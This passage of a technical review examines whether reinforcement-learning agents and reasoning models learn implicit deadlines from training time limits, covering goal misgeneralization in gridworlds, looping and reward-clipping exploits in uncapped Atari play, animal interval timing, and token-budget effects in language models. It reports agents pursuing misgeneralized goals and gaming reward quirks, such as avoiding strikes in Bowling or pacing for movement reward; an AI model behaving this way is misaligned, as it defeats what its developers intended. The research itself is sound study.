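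"Quickly" is a matter of degree, and some breakdowns take little training to repair. A hopper with a clock may fall over after step T because the clock reading is outside the range it trained on, and a little more training might teach the network to ignore the reading. The developer would then conclude that the hopper had been capable all along and might wrongly infer that its goal had a deadline.

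Where the tuning starts also matters. The hopper that leaps forward just before step 300 is already falling when the limit passes, so tuning that starts at step 301 can only teach it to recover from a fall. The developer has to start at an earlier step, which also changes how the hopper behaves before its limit.

Tuning can also create a skill instead of uncovering one. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a study of how tuned language models generalise, found evidence that fine-tuning builds new task-specific circuits for some simple tasks. The paper therefore limits fine-tuning to 650 examples to keep it distinct from training, and acknowledges that evaluating such measures of capability requires subjective judgement. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still lists how to separate capability failures from alignment failures in benchmark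 results as an open question.

The agents-and-devices test has a worse problem after a deadline. An agent that no longer cares about anything after step T may act at random or repeat itself, and the test would class it as a device, just as it would a robot that had lost its balance.

Recording skill and preference separately takes less work. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for 100 agents that differ only in their random seeds, testing each on the same 1,000 new levels. It measures capability by average episode length, since even an agent that moves at random usually reaches some goal object before time runs out. In Monster Gridworld, steps per item collected would reflect skill, and the share of those items that are shields would reflect preference. If steps per item stayed steady past step 25 while the share of shields became excessive,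 that would be good evidence that the agent had kept its skill.

### An example built to show the effect

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples, including Monster Gridworld, to produce goal misgeneralization. In a reply under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Shah says from memory that the team had the mechanism in mind from the start. Agents would need shields during training, and would keep collecting them in longer runs when they should be collecting apples.

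Getting this result took quite a bit of adjustment. At first the agents learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agents. In some versions the agents wandered without planning a path, perhaps because the apples and shields were so densely packed that planning helped little. Tree Gridworld was meant to be an endless version of the same game, but the team couldn't find an algorithm that learned even to collect shields, so they removed the shields.

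Other ideas did not appear in the paper. The team thought that a language model accustomed to summarising news might make up facts when it summarised essays without any. It sometimes did, but Shah remembers it behaving oddly in general rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

Monster Gridworld therefore shows that a longer run can expose a misgeneralized goal, but it is little evidence of how often goals misgeneralize in environments that weren't designed to cause it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found the known examples of goal misgeneralization sparse and open to interpretation. The review doesn't settle whether they are rare because AI systems aren't prone to the problem or because current systems aren't goal-directed enough to show it.

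### Training on more varied situations

Shah and colleagues discuss training on more varied situations as one remedy, and it worked for the 100-step agents. Their episodes lasted long enough to include grids without monsters, which corrected their preference for shields.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version of CoinRun, a platform game, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem.

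Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much variety in the training levels is enough. They write α for the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute call for different behavior. If returns range from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most α on average, because it does as well as possible in all the other levels. So if training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training could produce this agent. They then trained agents in three grid mazes with different values of α.

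| Maze | Intended goal | Easier substitute | Share α that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is the gap between its return and the best possible return. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels appear more and more often in training. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method they tried learned the intended goal with α at 1%. The methods still failed in some cases when such levels were rarer. In Keys and Chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training, because it estimated the best possible return from the best score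 so far, and agents rarely get high scores by chance in that maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to minimise its worst-case regret won't suffer from goal misgeneralization, but the proof covers only levels that training can generate. A time limit can keep the agent from reaching important situations during training. If every episode of Monster Gridworld starts with five monsters and stops after 25 steps, choosing the levels with the most regret will seldom produce a grid without monsters. To train the agent on such grids, the designers would have to vary the starting number of monsters or the episode length.

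When variety is introduced in training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then tested each agent on pairs of objects, including many it had never trained on. The agents' choices were consistent enough that object scores based on some of them correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object didn't have.

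Their model of this effect describes an agent by ten numbers, w. The value it puts on an object with features φ is φ · Sw, where the matrix S captures how strongly the network picks up each feature. Training on a goal with features φ changes w to roughly

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

where 1/τ is the value at which training on that goal settles. The change points only in the direction of the new goal's features, so it leaves preferences for unrelated features alone. If the agent already values the new goal, the fraction is small and it learns little more.

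By analogy, a 25-step agent that later trains on longer episodes might keep some of its preference for shields. The analogy is loose, because nothing in the second stage of Brown and Young's mazes penalised the old preferences, whereas an agent that collects useless shields in long episodes collects fewer apples. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one algorithm and one seed per agent. A version of their model that ignores the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

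## Atari agents when the cap on playing time is removed

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s, allow much longer runs than a small gridworld. A game normally ends when the player loses every life, and a skilled player can keep going for hours. Researchers run more than 60 of these games through an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment, long a standard test for reinforcement-learning agents.

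Most researchers also cap the playing time. In 2019 the usual cap was 30 minutes, though Machado and colleagues used 5 minutes in an influential set of recommendations. The console runs at 60 frames a second and agents typically choose an action every four frames, so these caps allow 27,000 and 4,500 decisions respectively.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that researchers should drop the cap on playing time. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score mostly reflects the time allowed, and a 30-minute cap gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Good agents all reach the cap with nearly the same score, which hides any difference between them. Human record holders played for several hours.

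The cap exists because a few games might never end without it. SABER, the benchmark that Toromanoff and colleagues proposed, instead ends a run after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours in total, which is 200 times the usual cap.

### Scores against the world records

Toromanoff and colleagues tested two agents. Rainbow combines six improvements to a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Rainbow-IQN, their own agent, replaces one of the six with a more flexible way of predicting the whole range of possible returns. Each agent trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play. Their score s compares the agent with the human world record:

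$$s = \frac{a - r}{|w - r|}$$

Here a is the agent's score, r is the score of random play, and w is the record. The table covers the 58 games that have a record.

| | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow-IQN, median | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN, mean | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rainbow, median | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
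| Rainbow, mean | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow, games above the record | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Removing the 30-minute cap raises Rainbow-IQN's mean score by half but hardly moves the median, because the agent's score is exactly the same with and without the cap in 54 of the 61 games it played. In those games it earned nothing after 30 minutes, and in 34 of them it earned nothing after the first five.

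About 95% of the rise in the mean comes from Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender, where Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues call these scores infinite and count each as 200% of the record. Most of the remaining rise comes from Enduro, a driving game. The small rise in the median comes from Asteroids and Defender, which move from below the median to above it.

| Rainbow-IQN's score | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
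|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 130,475 | 839,433 | Endless |
| Asteroids | 30,839 | 159,426 | Endless |
| Defender | 19,004 | 24,926 | Endless |
| Enduro | 373 | 2,317 | 5,147 |
| Elevator Action | 12,455 | 77,010 | 77,010 |
| Bank Heist | 1,412 | 1,412 | 1,412 |

In Enduro, the agent played with steady skill and then lost in an ordinary way. It earned about 75 points a minute in the first five minutes and 78 a minute up to half an hour. Its final score corresponds to a little over an hour of play at that rate.

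Agents that can play endlessly don't always keep scoring at the same rate. In Defender, the agent scored about 3,800 points a minute in the first five minutes and about 240 a minute afterwards. At the slower rate, it would score about 1.4 million points in 100 hours, roughly a quarter of the human record, so counting the game as 200% of the record is generous.

In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN played endlessly in all five of its training runs. Rainbow did so in none of its five, averaging about 1,700 points compared with 1,000 for random play. Both agents had trained on the same game without a cap, so the difference came from how well each algorithm learned.

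### Loops and standing still

In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the agent changes level. Rainbow-IQN learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out, and never reached a good score. Toromanoff and colleagues found very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

They describe these loops as habits that the agent finds early and repeats for the rest of training. The loop gives a small, steady reward, and random exploration is too weak to find anything better. The training method may make this worse by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, so that a large bonus for reaching the next level counts no more than a small reward for staying.

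In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes because its rewards were clipped. Ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300 points, which the agent receives as 1, so it gets more reward by knocking the pins down one at a time. It scored about 30 points out of 300. Someone watching might take it for a poor bowler, although it was doing well by the clipped rewards it received.

The long runs did little to expose the loops. In all five games, the score without a cap was the same as the score at 30 minutes, and in four of them it was also the same as the score at 5 minutes. The loop in Bank Heist ended either because the game itself stopped the run or because the agent went five minutes without reward, not because of the cap.

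In Tennis, agents learn to do nothing. Random play loses almost every game in the match, for an average score of about −24, while an agent that never serves finishes at about 0. Without a rule to end it, such a match would go on forever, but Toromanoff and colleagues note that agents also learn to do this under a time cap. A tester who looked only at minute 31 could wrongly conclude that the agent had just stopped playing, when it had been standing still since the first point.

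In River Raid, the agents shoot fuel containers, which earns points at once, instead of picking them up to fly for longer, and they soon die. This might also suggest that the agents give little weight to the future, but Toromanoff and colleagues attribute it to missing background knowledge, since a human player already knows what fuel is for.

### Why the loops can't be signs of a deadline

SABER applies the same rules in training and testing, so its agents also trained without the cap and had no 5-minute or 30-minute limit from which to learn a deadline. The loops therefore come from the rewards and weak exploration. For the same reason, SABER does not test agents past their training limit. Its 5-minute and 30-minute columns only show the same uncapped agents earlier in play.

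Agents that did train under a cap would probably have learned little from it. With the usual discount of 0.99, their effective horizon is about 100 decisions, or under seven seconds of play. If they treated a 30-minute cap as the end of all reward, that horizon would shrink only to about 99.6 decisions, and even a 5-minute cap would leave it at about 98. Atari is therefore poorly suited to finding a learned deadline, though it is useful for studying the many other things that can go wrong in a long run.

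### Frozen games and counters that roll over

Some breakdowns in long runs come from emulator bugs rather than the agent. Without a cap, Battle Zone froze regularly and Yars' Revenge less often. Once a game froze, even 20 hours of random button presses neither earned a reward nor ended the game. A single freeze could spoil a whole training run, which is one reason for SABER's five-minute rule. Toromanoff and colleagues found these bugs by chance and think other games may have them too.

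A run can also stall for a long time because the agent hasn't learned to press the right key. Breakout and many other games require the player to press a particular key, usually "fire", at the start or after a lost life. Toromanoff and colleagues don't count this as a bug, since a general agent should learn to press the key.

The most misleading fault is in Asterix, where the emulator sends a reward of minus one million and resets the score to zero when a player reaches a million points. The first version of Rainbow that Toromanoff and colleagues trained learned to play almost perfectly and passed the million mark many times before it died. Because of the resets, its scores climbed to a million during training and then seemed to collapse to random values below that.

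The fault can reverse a comparison between agents. An agent that dies at 900,000 points records 900,000, while a better one that dies at 1,050,000 records only 50,000. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. No game they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000, so they advise ignoring any larger loss as a probable rollover. Clipping would reduce the loss of a million points to −1 in the reward the agent receives, so its play might hardly get worse even though its reported score collapsed.

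The emulator is also deterministic, so an agent can earn a high score by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, Toromanoff and colleagues follow Machado's group in making the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

### Other runs without a cap

A year before SABER, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, removed the time limit for one game, Atlantis, after noticing that their agent's score always jumped to around 3 million and then stayed there. The agent had reached the time limit built into Gym. Without the limit, it scored 62 million.

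The agent kept learning while it played, and one long episode filled half of its store of past experience, which held the latest million steps. As a result, it became excellent at the later part of the game but lost some of its skill at the beginning. When the episode ended, the agent lost the next few games quickly, then recovered and reached 30 million.

The scores collapsed after a very long run because the agent forgot how to play the start of the game, not the part beyond the old limit. On a graph, this would look much like what one might expect from an agent whose goal had expired. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar suggest using a larger store of past experience, keeping fewer of the late steps, or training separate models for the later stages. Running the agent with learning switched off would avoid the problem.

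*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) removes time-based resets from standard tasks, including Atari games, which then restart only when the agent has lost all its lives. It compares agents that count reward across restarts with agents that count reward only up to the next restart. In most cases, the agents that counted reward across restarts earned it at a higher rate but needed more restarts. A likely reason is that death only interrupts their reward, whereas it ends all the reward that the other agents count. The difference in goal scope therefore seems to affect how readily an agent risks its life.

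Some scores labelled "SABER" still come from capped play. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) lists SABER scores for many agents but takes them from the original papers, including the Rainbow paper, which used a 30-minute cap. In that list, SABER refers to the comparison with world records, limited to 200% per game, not to the length of play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the best mean on this scale as 76.67%, for an agent called LBC. LBC's mean is over 11,000% against the older baseline, a person with two hours of practice.

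Tests of vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, have moved further from open-ended play. *AtariBench* (2026) scores each model over a fixed 30 seconds and immediately restarts the game if it ends early. When play continues until the game is over, the wording of the prompt can change how many risks a model takes and therefore how long it plays. *VideoGameBench* (2025) stops a model that has spent $30 without reaching a new checkpoint, mainly to cut off long loops.

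### Counting loops in Pokémon Red

In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) measured how often agents get stuck in loops. They trained agents with PPO on the opening of the role-playing game Pokémon Red, where the player must leave a house, explore a town and win a battle. Without countermeasures, agents learned to pace between two tiles, because moving earned a small reward, or pressed the same button repeatedly.

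Their list of rewards shows how pacing can earn more than finishing the task. In the first task, the episode ends when the agent leaves the house, which earns about 15 points for reaching a new map. Each step between two tiles earns at least 0.2, so with their discount of 0.999, about 80 steps of pacing are worth more than leaving. An agent that cares about the rest of the episode can therefore have a good reason to stay indoors, and the reason is stronger in a longer episode.

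Another cause was a lack of memory. The agent sees only recent frames, so a place it has already searched looks much like a new one. When Mudireddy and Patibandla added a map of visited tiles to the observations, the average number of different positions per episode rose from 34 to 48.

Some apparent loops came from the controls. In Pokémon Red, the first press of a direction key only turns the character, and the second moves it. When the environment treated a single press as a full step, the agent spun on the spot.

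Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times, or if a detector of repeated button patterns triggered more than 20 times. By that definition, 41.2% of 1,000 episodes were loops. After they added small penalties for revisiting tiles and repeating buttons, the share fell to 4.7%.

Part of that drop comes from the method itself, because the penalties target almost exactly what the measure counts. Mudireddy and Patibandla also report success rates only for the finished system, which left the house in about 65% of episodes, so it's unclear how much the agents gained from looping less. The 41.2% figure is still a useful warning, because all of those loops occurred during ordinary training episodes, before anyone had extended a run.

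## Animals and networks that learn an interval: testing past the expected time

An agent that isn't shown a clock, like those in Monster Gridworld, can learn a deadline only if it tracks time in some other way. Psychologists have studied this ability in animals for decades. Their standard test continues a trial past the moment when the animal expects food, much as a tester runs an agent past step T.

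### The peak procedure

The test builds on a simpler one, the fixed-interval schedule. A light comes on, and the first lever press after a set time, say 30 seconds, earns a food pellet and ends the trial. Earlier presses have no effect. Trained animals wait at first, then start pressing well before the food is due. *A multilayer drift‐diffusion broadcast model* gives the example of animals that start responding about 5 seconds into a 10-second delay and about 12 seconds into a 24-second one.

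A fixed-interval trial can't show when the animal's expectation is strongest, or whether it fades, because the food ends the trial. Catania in 1970 and Roberts in 1981 developed the peak procedure to solve this problem. In this procedure, some trials begin exactly like the others but continue for several times the trained interval without food.

*Modeling Interval Timing by Recurrent Neural Nets* (Raphan, Dorokhin and Delamater, 2019) describes a test of sixteen rats past the time when they expected food. A tone signaled that food would be available after 5 seconds, and a flashing light signaled 30 seconds. Both signals lasted 80 seconds. The rats had 40 training sessions, each with 16 trials of each kind. In the later sessions, food was available on a quarter of the tone trials and three quarters of the light trials.

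On the trials without food, the rats pressed fastest about 5 seconds after the tone began, then quickly slowed down. With the light, their pressing increased more slowly, peaked at about 30 seconds and declined gradually. Late in the tone, the rats pressed less than they had before it started. Raphan and colleagues take this as a sign that the rats had learned to hold back during a period when food never came.

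According to *Is the scalar property of interval timing preserved after hippocampus lesions?*, the curve's standard deviation grows in proportion to the trained time. Psychologists call this the scalar property. If a rat's presses spread over about 3 seconds on either side of a 10-second target, they would spread over about 9 seconds on either side of a 30-second one.

### Why a peak is stronger evidence than a stop

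A rat's pressing rises to a peak near the trained interval while the signal stays the same, and the same rat, in the same session, peaks at 5 seconds with one signal and at 30 seconds with another. Being full, being tired, or giving up after a certain number of presses without food could explain why pressing falls, but not why it peaks at these times. A rat that had learned only that the light means food, and not when, would press at a steady high rate throughout.

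Experimenters can also interrupt the signal. *Relativity Theory and Time Perception* describes trials in which a gap of 1 to 30 seconds begins 15 seconds after the light comes on. Suppose the trained interval is 30 seconds and the gap lasts 10. A rat should press most at 30 seconds if its clock ignores the gap, at 40 if its clock pauses, and at 55 if its clock restarts from zero. Meck (2001), in *Interval Timing and Genomics*, writes that mice behave as if they had an internal stopwatch that can run, stop and reset.

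The fall in responding after the peak is less automatic than the rise before it. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* cites evidence from Balcı and colleagues that animals don't at first stop responding right after the expected time, and need a number of long trials to learn to stop. An animal can therefore know how to time the interval and still keep pressing, because it has never experienced the expected time passing without food.

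Reinforcement-learning agents are in that situation when a tester runs them past their training time limit. Training never went beyond step T, so the test is their first long trial, and they can't learn to stop during it because learning is switched off. An agent that carries on may have no clock, or it may have one it never had a use for after T.

Raphan and colleagues also fitted a small recurrent network to the rats' pressing. Each unit in a recurrent network receives some of its own earlier output, and the strength of this feedback determines how quickly its activity builds up and fades. The network reproduced the rats' curves without a component that ticks. This shows that a network can store an interval in its connections, but not that training by reward would produce such a network, because they fitted this one directly to the rats' behaviour.

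### Reproducing an interval with and without memory

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a task adapted from research on monkeys. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by moving its gaze. A red flash starts an interval and a yellow flash ends it. The agent then waits before looking at a target, and it earns a reward only if its wait is close enough to the interval. The intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds.

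One agent had an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from each step to the next. The other had a feedforward network, which chooses each action from the current image alone. The agent with memory became almost perfectly accurate. It also reproduced new intervals, both between and beyond the ten it had trained on, so it had not just memorised those ten.

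Deverett and colleagues found the agent's clock by summarising the activity of its 128 memory units as a single number. This number climbed steadily after the red flash. At the yellow flash it began to fall, and it took as long to return to its starting value as it had taken to climb.

The agent without memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. It tended to make short intervals too long and long ones too short, and it did worse on untrained intervals. It kept time by moving its gaze along a fixed path after the red flash. When the yellow flash came, it turned onto a second path that led to the target. After a longer interval, its gaze had moved further along the first path and took longer to reach the target. What the agent saw depended on where it was looking, so it could use its gaze position in place of a memory.

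Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy". In biology, stigmergy is coordination through changes to the environment, such as the trails ants leave for each other. Here the agent leaves the trace for itself. Deverett et al. also mention a study in which rats that had to time an interval developed fixed movement routines that lasted about as long as the interval.

Deverett and colleagues tested two variations that bear on how easily an agent can develop a clock. In the first, they froze the LSTM at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. The agent learned the task just as well, presumably because even a random recurrent network's activity changes enough from step to step for the trained layers to work out the time. In the second, they computed the learning targets over segments of only 10 frames, though they still trained the LSTM on sequences of 100. This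 severely impaired the agent without memory but not the agent with memory. Short learning segments therefore don't stop a recurrent agent from timing much longer intervals.

### Keeping a beat during a video

*Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of an agent trained to keep a regular beat. At each frame of a video, the agent either moved on or marked the end of an interval. If the target was four steps, it earned 1 point each time it marked a fourth frame and lost 1 for marking at the wrong time or missing a mark. Separate agents, each with an LSTM, trained on targets of two, three, four and five steps, in episodes five times as long as the target.

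In the agent with a target of four steps, activity in the LSTM rose and fell every four steps. The units that most influenced the decision to mark an interval had the largest swings, and their activity peaked on the steps that earned a reward. Pednekar and colleagues also trained an agent to start only when a red frame appeared. In that agent, large swings at about the target period began only after the red frame, which suggests that they were part of the timing rather than a general property of the network.

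The trained agent could keep time without cues from the video, earning the maximum of 5 points on a blank video and 4.35 on a sequence of random frames. But agents trained from the start on blank video, a single repeated frame or random frames never learned the task, so coherent images seem to help the network build its internal clock. Removing all visible signs of time at the test may therefore leave the agent's internal clock running.

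This agent's clock would be of little use for a deadline, though, because its pattern repeats every four steps. The pattern is the same at step 20 as at step 24, so by itself it can't show that an episode is about to end. The count in Deverett and colleagues' LSTM could do so in principle, since it keeps rising throughout the interval.

### An oven with a hidden timer

Both of those tasks reward the agent for good timing, but one task in *Chronocooked*, a set of tasks from the same group (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), rewards only the result. The agent works in a tiny kitchen, where it picks up an onion, puts it in an oven, waits for the soup and delivers it to a counter. Delivery earns 1 point and ends the episode. The agent never sees the oven's target duration, and nothing in its observations changes when the soup is ready.

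Trying to take the soup early has no effect and no penalty, so an agent can get the full reward without any sense of time by standing at the oven and trying at every step until the soup comes out. To see whether agents do more than this, Pednekar and colleagues measure the "first oven check", the reading of the hidden timer when the agent starts the unbroken run of attempts that ends with the soup. The measure is zero for an agent that tries from the start and close to the target duration for one that waits until about the right moment. It corresponds to the point at which a rat on a fixed-interval schedule switches from waiting to pressing.

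Pednekar and colleagues compared a convolutional network (CNN), which processes images and has no memory, with two recurrent networks. These were an LSTM and a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN), which more closely resembles biological neurons. Each recurrent network had 8, 125 or 256 memory units. They trained each version four times on each of six target durations between 4 and 24 steps.

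At least one run of every version learned to deliver soup, so success at the task doesn't show which agents keep time. The time of an agent's first oven check is more informative. The CNN first checked almost immediately at every target duration. With 125 or 256 units, both recurrent networks, the LSTM and the CTRNN, waited before checking, and waited longer for longer targets. The LSTM's first check was generally closer to the target. These recurrent networks learned to time the oven even though constant checking would have earned just as much reward.

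Pednekar and colleagues also checked whether the agents timed the wait with a fixed routine of movements, as the memoryless agent did with its gaze. They counted the different action sequences each agent used while it waited. The recurrent agents used many sequences and the CNN used few, and the researchers interpret the variety as a sign of an internal clock. This evidence is indirect because each sequence came from a different starting position, so an agent that had learned a separate fixed routine for every position would also have a high count.

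None of the agents had all the features of the scalar property, so a tester looking for a clock in an agent shouldn't expect its timing errors to grow in proportion to the interval, as an animal's do.

### New durations

In a harder version of the task, the agent can take the soup out at any time but gets the full reward only if it does so within a set margin of the target. The oven's appearance shows which of several targets applies. Training starts with one target and adds another whenever the agent reaches an average reward of 0.8.

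When the agents were allowed a margin for error, 83% of the CTRNN runs mastered all five targets within the training budget, compared with 42% of the LSTM runs. When they had to hit the exact step, the LSTM could learn at least one target, but the CTRNN couldn't learn any. The third and fourth targets didn't take significantly more training than the ones before them, but the fifth did. The agents learned each new duration through further training, so the result doesn't show that they could produce a new duration without it.

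The CNN had ignored the time when it could keep trying the oven, but it learned to time a single target when errors reduced its reward. Only one of its runs did so without a margin. Whether a memoryless agent keeps time can thus depend on whether timing increases its reward.

Another task tests agents on durations they did not see in training. The oven now signals when the soup is ready, and it runs for either a short or a long time, such as 4 or 12 steps. The agent must take the soup to one counter after a short run and to another after a long one. Pednekar and colleagues trained agents on 14 such pairs of durations, then tested them on all the durations in between and on durations up to four steps beyond the longer one.

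| Network | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Of those, runs that sorted short from long |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, no memory | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |

The smallest recurrent networks' perfect scores are weak evidence, because few of their runs learned to deliver soup at all. In the larger recurrent networks, the share of "long" choices rose smoothly as the unfamiliar durations increased, much as it does in people. Every agent that had learned to sort the two trained durations also sorted the new ones without extra training. These agents kept both their skill and their sense of time for four steps past the longest interval they had trained on, a small extension compared with the hopper's million-step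 runs.

### Implicit deadlines without a clock input

These experiments show that leaving the remaining time out of an agent's inputs, as Pardo and colleagues did in two of their three set-ups, doesn't rule out a learned deadline. A recurrent network can count steps from the start of an episode, when training code normally clears its memory. A network without memory can use its own movements to track time, provided that its inputs show where they have taken it. Either kind of agent could act differently near step T without a clock in its inputs. Holding a visible clock constant during testing wouldn't rule out a learned deadline either, because the network could still keep its own count.

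It is less certain that an agent learns such a count during ordinary training, because time affects the reward in all of these tasks. Even in the oven task, where constant checking works, a hidden timer delays the only reward in every episode. By contrast, an ordinary time limit may affect the reward very little. The hopper gained only one leap from knowing its limit, and a 30-minute cap hardly affects an Atari agent. Chronocooked has a 200-step time limit, but an agent that delivers its soup within a few dozen steps gains little from learning when the limit comes.

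The intervals were also short. The longest was 100 frames, while many environments stop an episode after 1,000 steps or more. Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, report that agents with an LSTM don't learn robustly across a wide range of time scales. They built a memory that does better, in which each unit responds most strongly at a particular delay after an event. Like an animal's sense of time, it is less precise for longer delays. The spread of each unit's response, as a fraction of its delay, is

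$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k+1}}$$

where k is a number that the designers choose. With k = 8, for example, the fraction is one third. A unit that responds most strongly 30 steps after the start of the episode has a spread of 10 steps, and one that does so after 900 steps has a spread of 300. A network could sharpen its estimate by combining many units. But if an agent's sense of a distant time limit were this vague, its behaviour might start to change hundreds of steps before T, and a tester who expected an abrupt change could mistake it for a gradual loss of skill.

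## Language models run past their trained token budget

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is one step. It reads everything it has written so far before it writes more, so it could keep track of how many tokens it has used. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers.

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Each attempt at a question is an episode, and the time limit is a cap on the number of tokens. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer earns 0. A tester can run such a model past its limit just by raising the cap. Users do this routinely, because reasoning models often solve harder problems when they can write more.

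### How the cap penalises long answers

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. The push that attempt i receives is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where r_i is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that out of eight attempts two are correct, three are wrong and three reach the cap. The mean is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the correct attempts get a push of about +1.7 and all the others get about −0.6. An attempt that was one line away from the right answer when the cap stopped it counts the same as a wrong one. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards don't differ, and the question teaches the model nothing.

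In Pardo and colleagues' terms, GRPO treats the timeout as a real ending. It has no value estimate, so it can't credit actions for reward that would come after the cap, whereas the agent in their three-step grid could.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, set out what this does to a model that later gets more room. Training maximises the expected reward r(y, z) of an attempt z at a question with the correct answer y, within a training budget:

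$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y,z)\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |z| \le H_{\text{train}}$$

The user wants a high reward under a test budget H_test that may be many times larger than the training budget H_train. Wu and colleagues say a model extrapolates if it is more accurate with H_test than with H_train, and they argue that ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Only attempts that finish within H_train earn any reward, so training favours stopping before or near that point. A model that continues has to write in situations it never saw in training, and its working often becomes repetitive and wordy. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier efforts to train models to extrapolate stopped making progress at three or four times the training budget.

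### Training the same models under different caps

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested the first part of that argument by setting the caps themselves. They used GRPO to train three small open models on competition mathematics under caps of 1k to 8k tokens, with three runs for each combination of model and cap. They then tested the models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with budgets of up to 64k tokens for the Qwen model and 16k for the other two.

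The table compares each trained model with the original model at the same test budget. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and the lengths are averages at the largest budget.

| Model and training cap | Accuracy change at the cap | Accuracy change at the largest budget | Answer length, original | Answer length, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4k | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27.3k | 5.0k |
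| Qwen3.5-4B, 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27.3k | 6.2k |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6.9k | 1.1k |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6.9k | 1.9k |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6.1k | 1.0k |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6.1k | 2.0k |

All 18 runs showed this reversal. Zavidnyi and colleagues call the effect budget internalization. As the budget grows, the original model keeps writing more and improving, while the trained model's answers hardly get longer or better.

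Part of the gain at the token cap comes from finishing an answer within it. With a cap of 4k tokens, the original Qwen ran out of tokens on every AIME problem. Making it give its best answer at that point raised its accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and by 56.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it had often got far enough to answer but kept writing.

The trained models continue somewhat past their token cap. In one set of runs, Qwen trained with an 8k-token cap scored 50.4% with 8k tokens and 56.5% with 16k, so some of its correct answers came too late to have earned reward in training. Its score stayed at 56.5% with 32k and 64k tokens, while the original model's rose to 78.8%.

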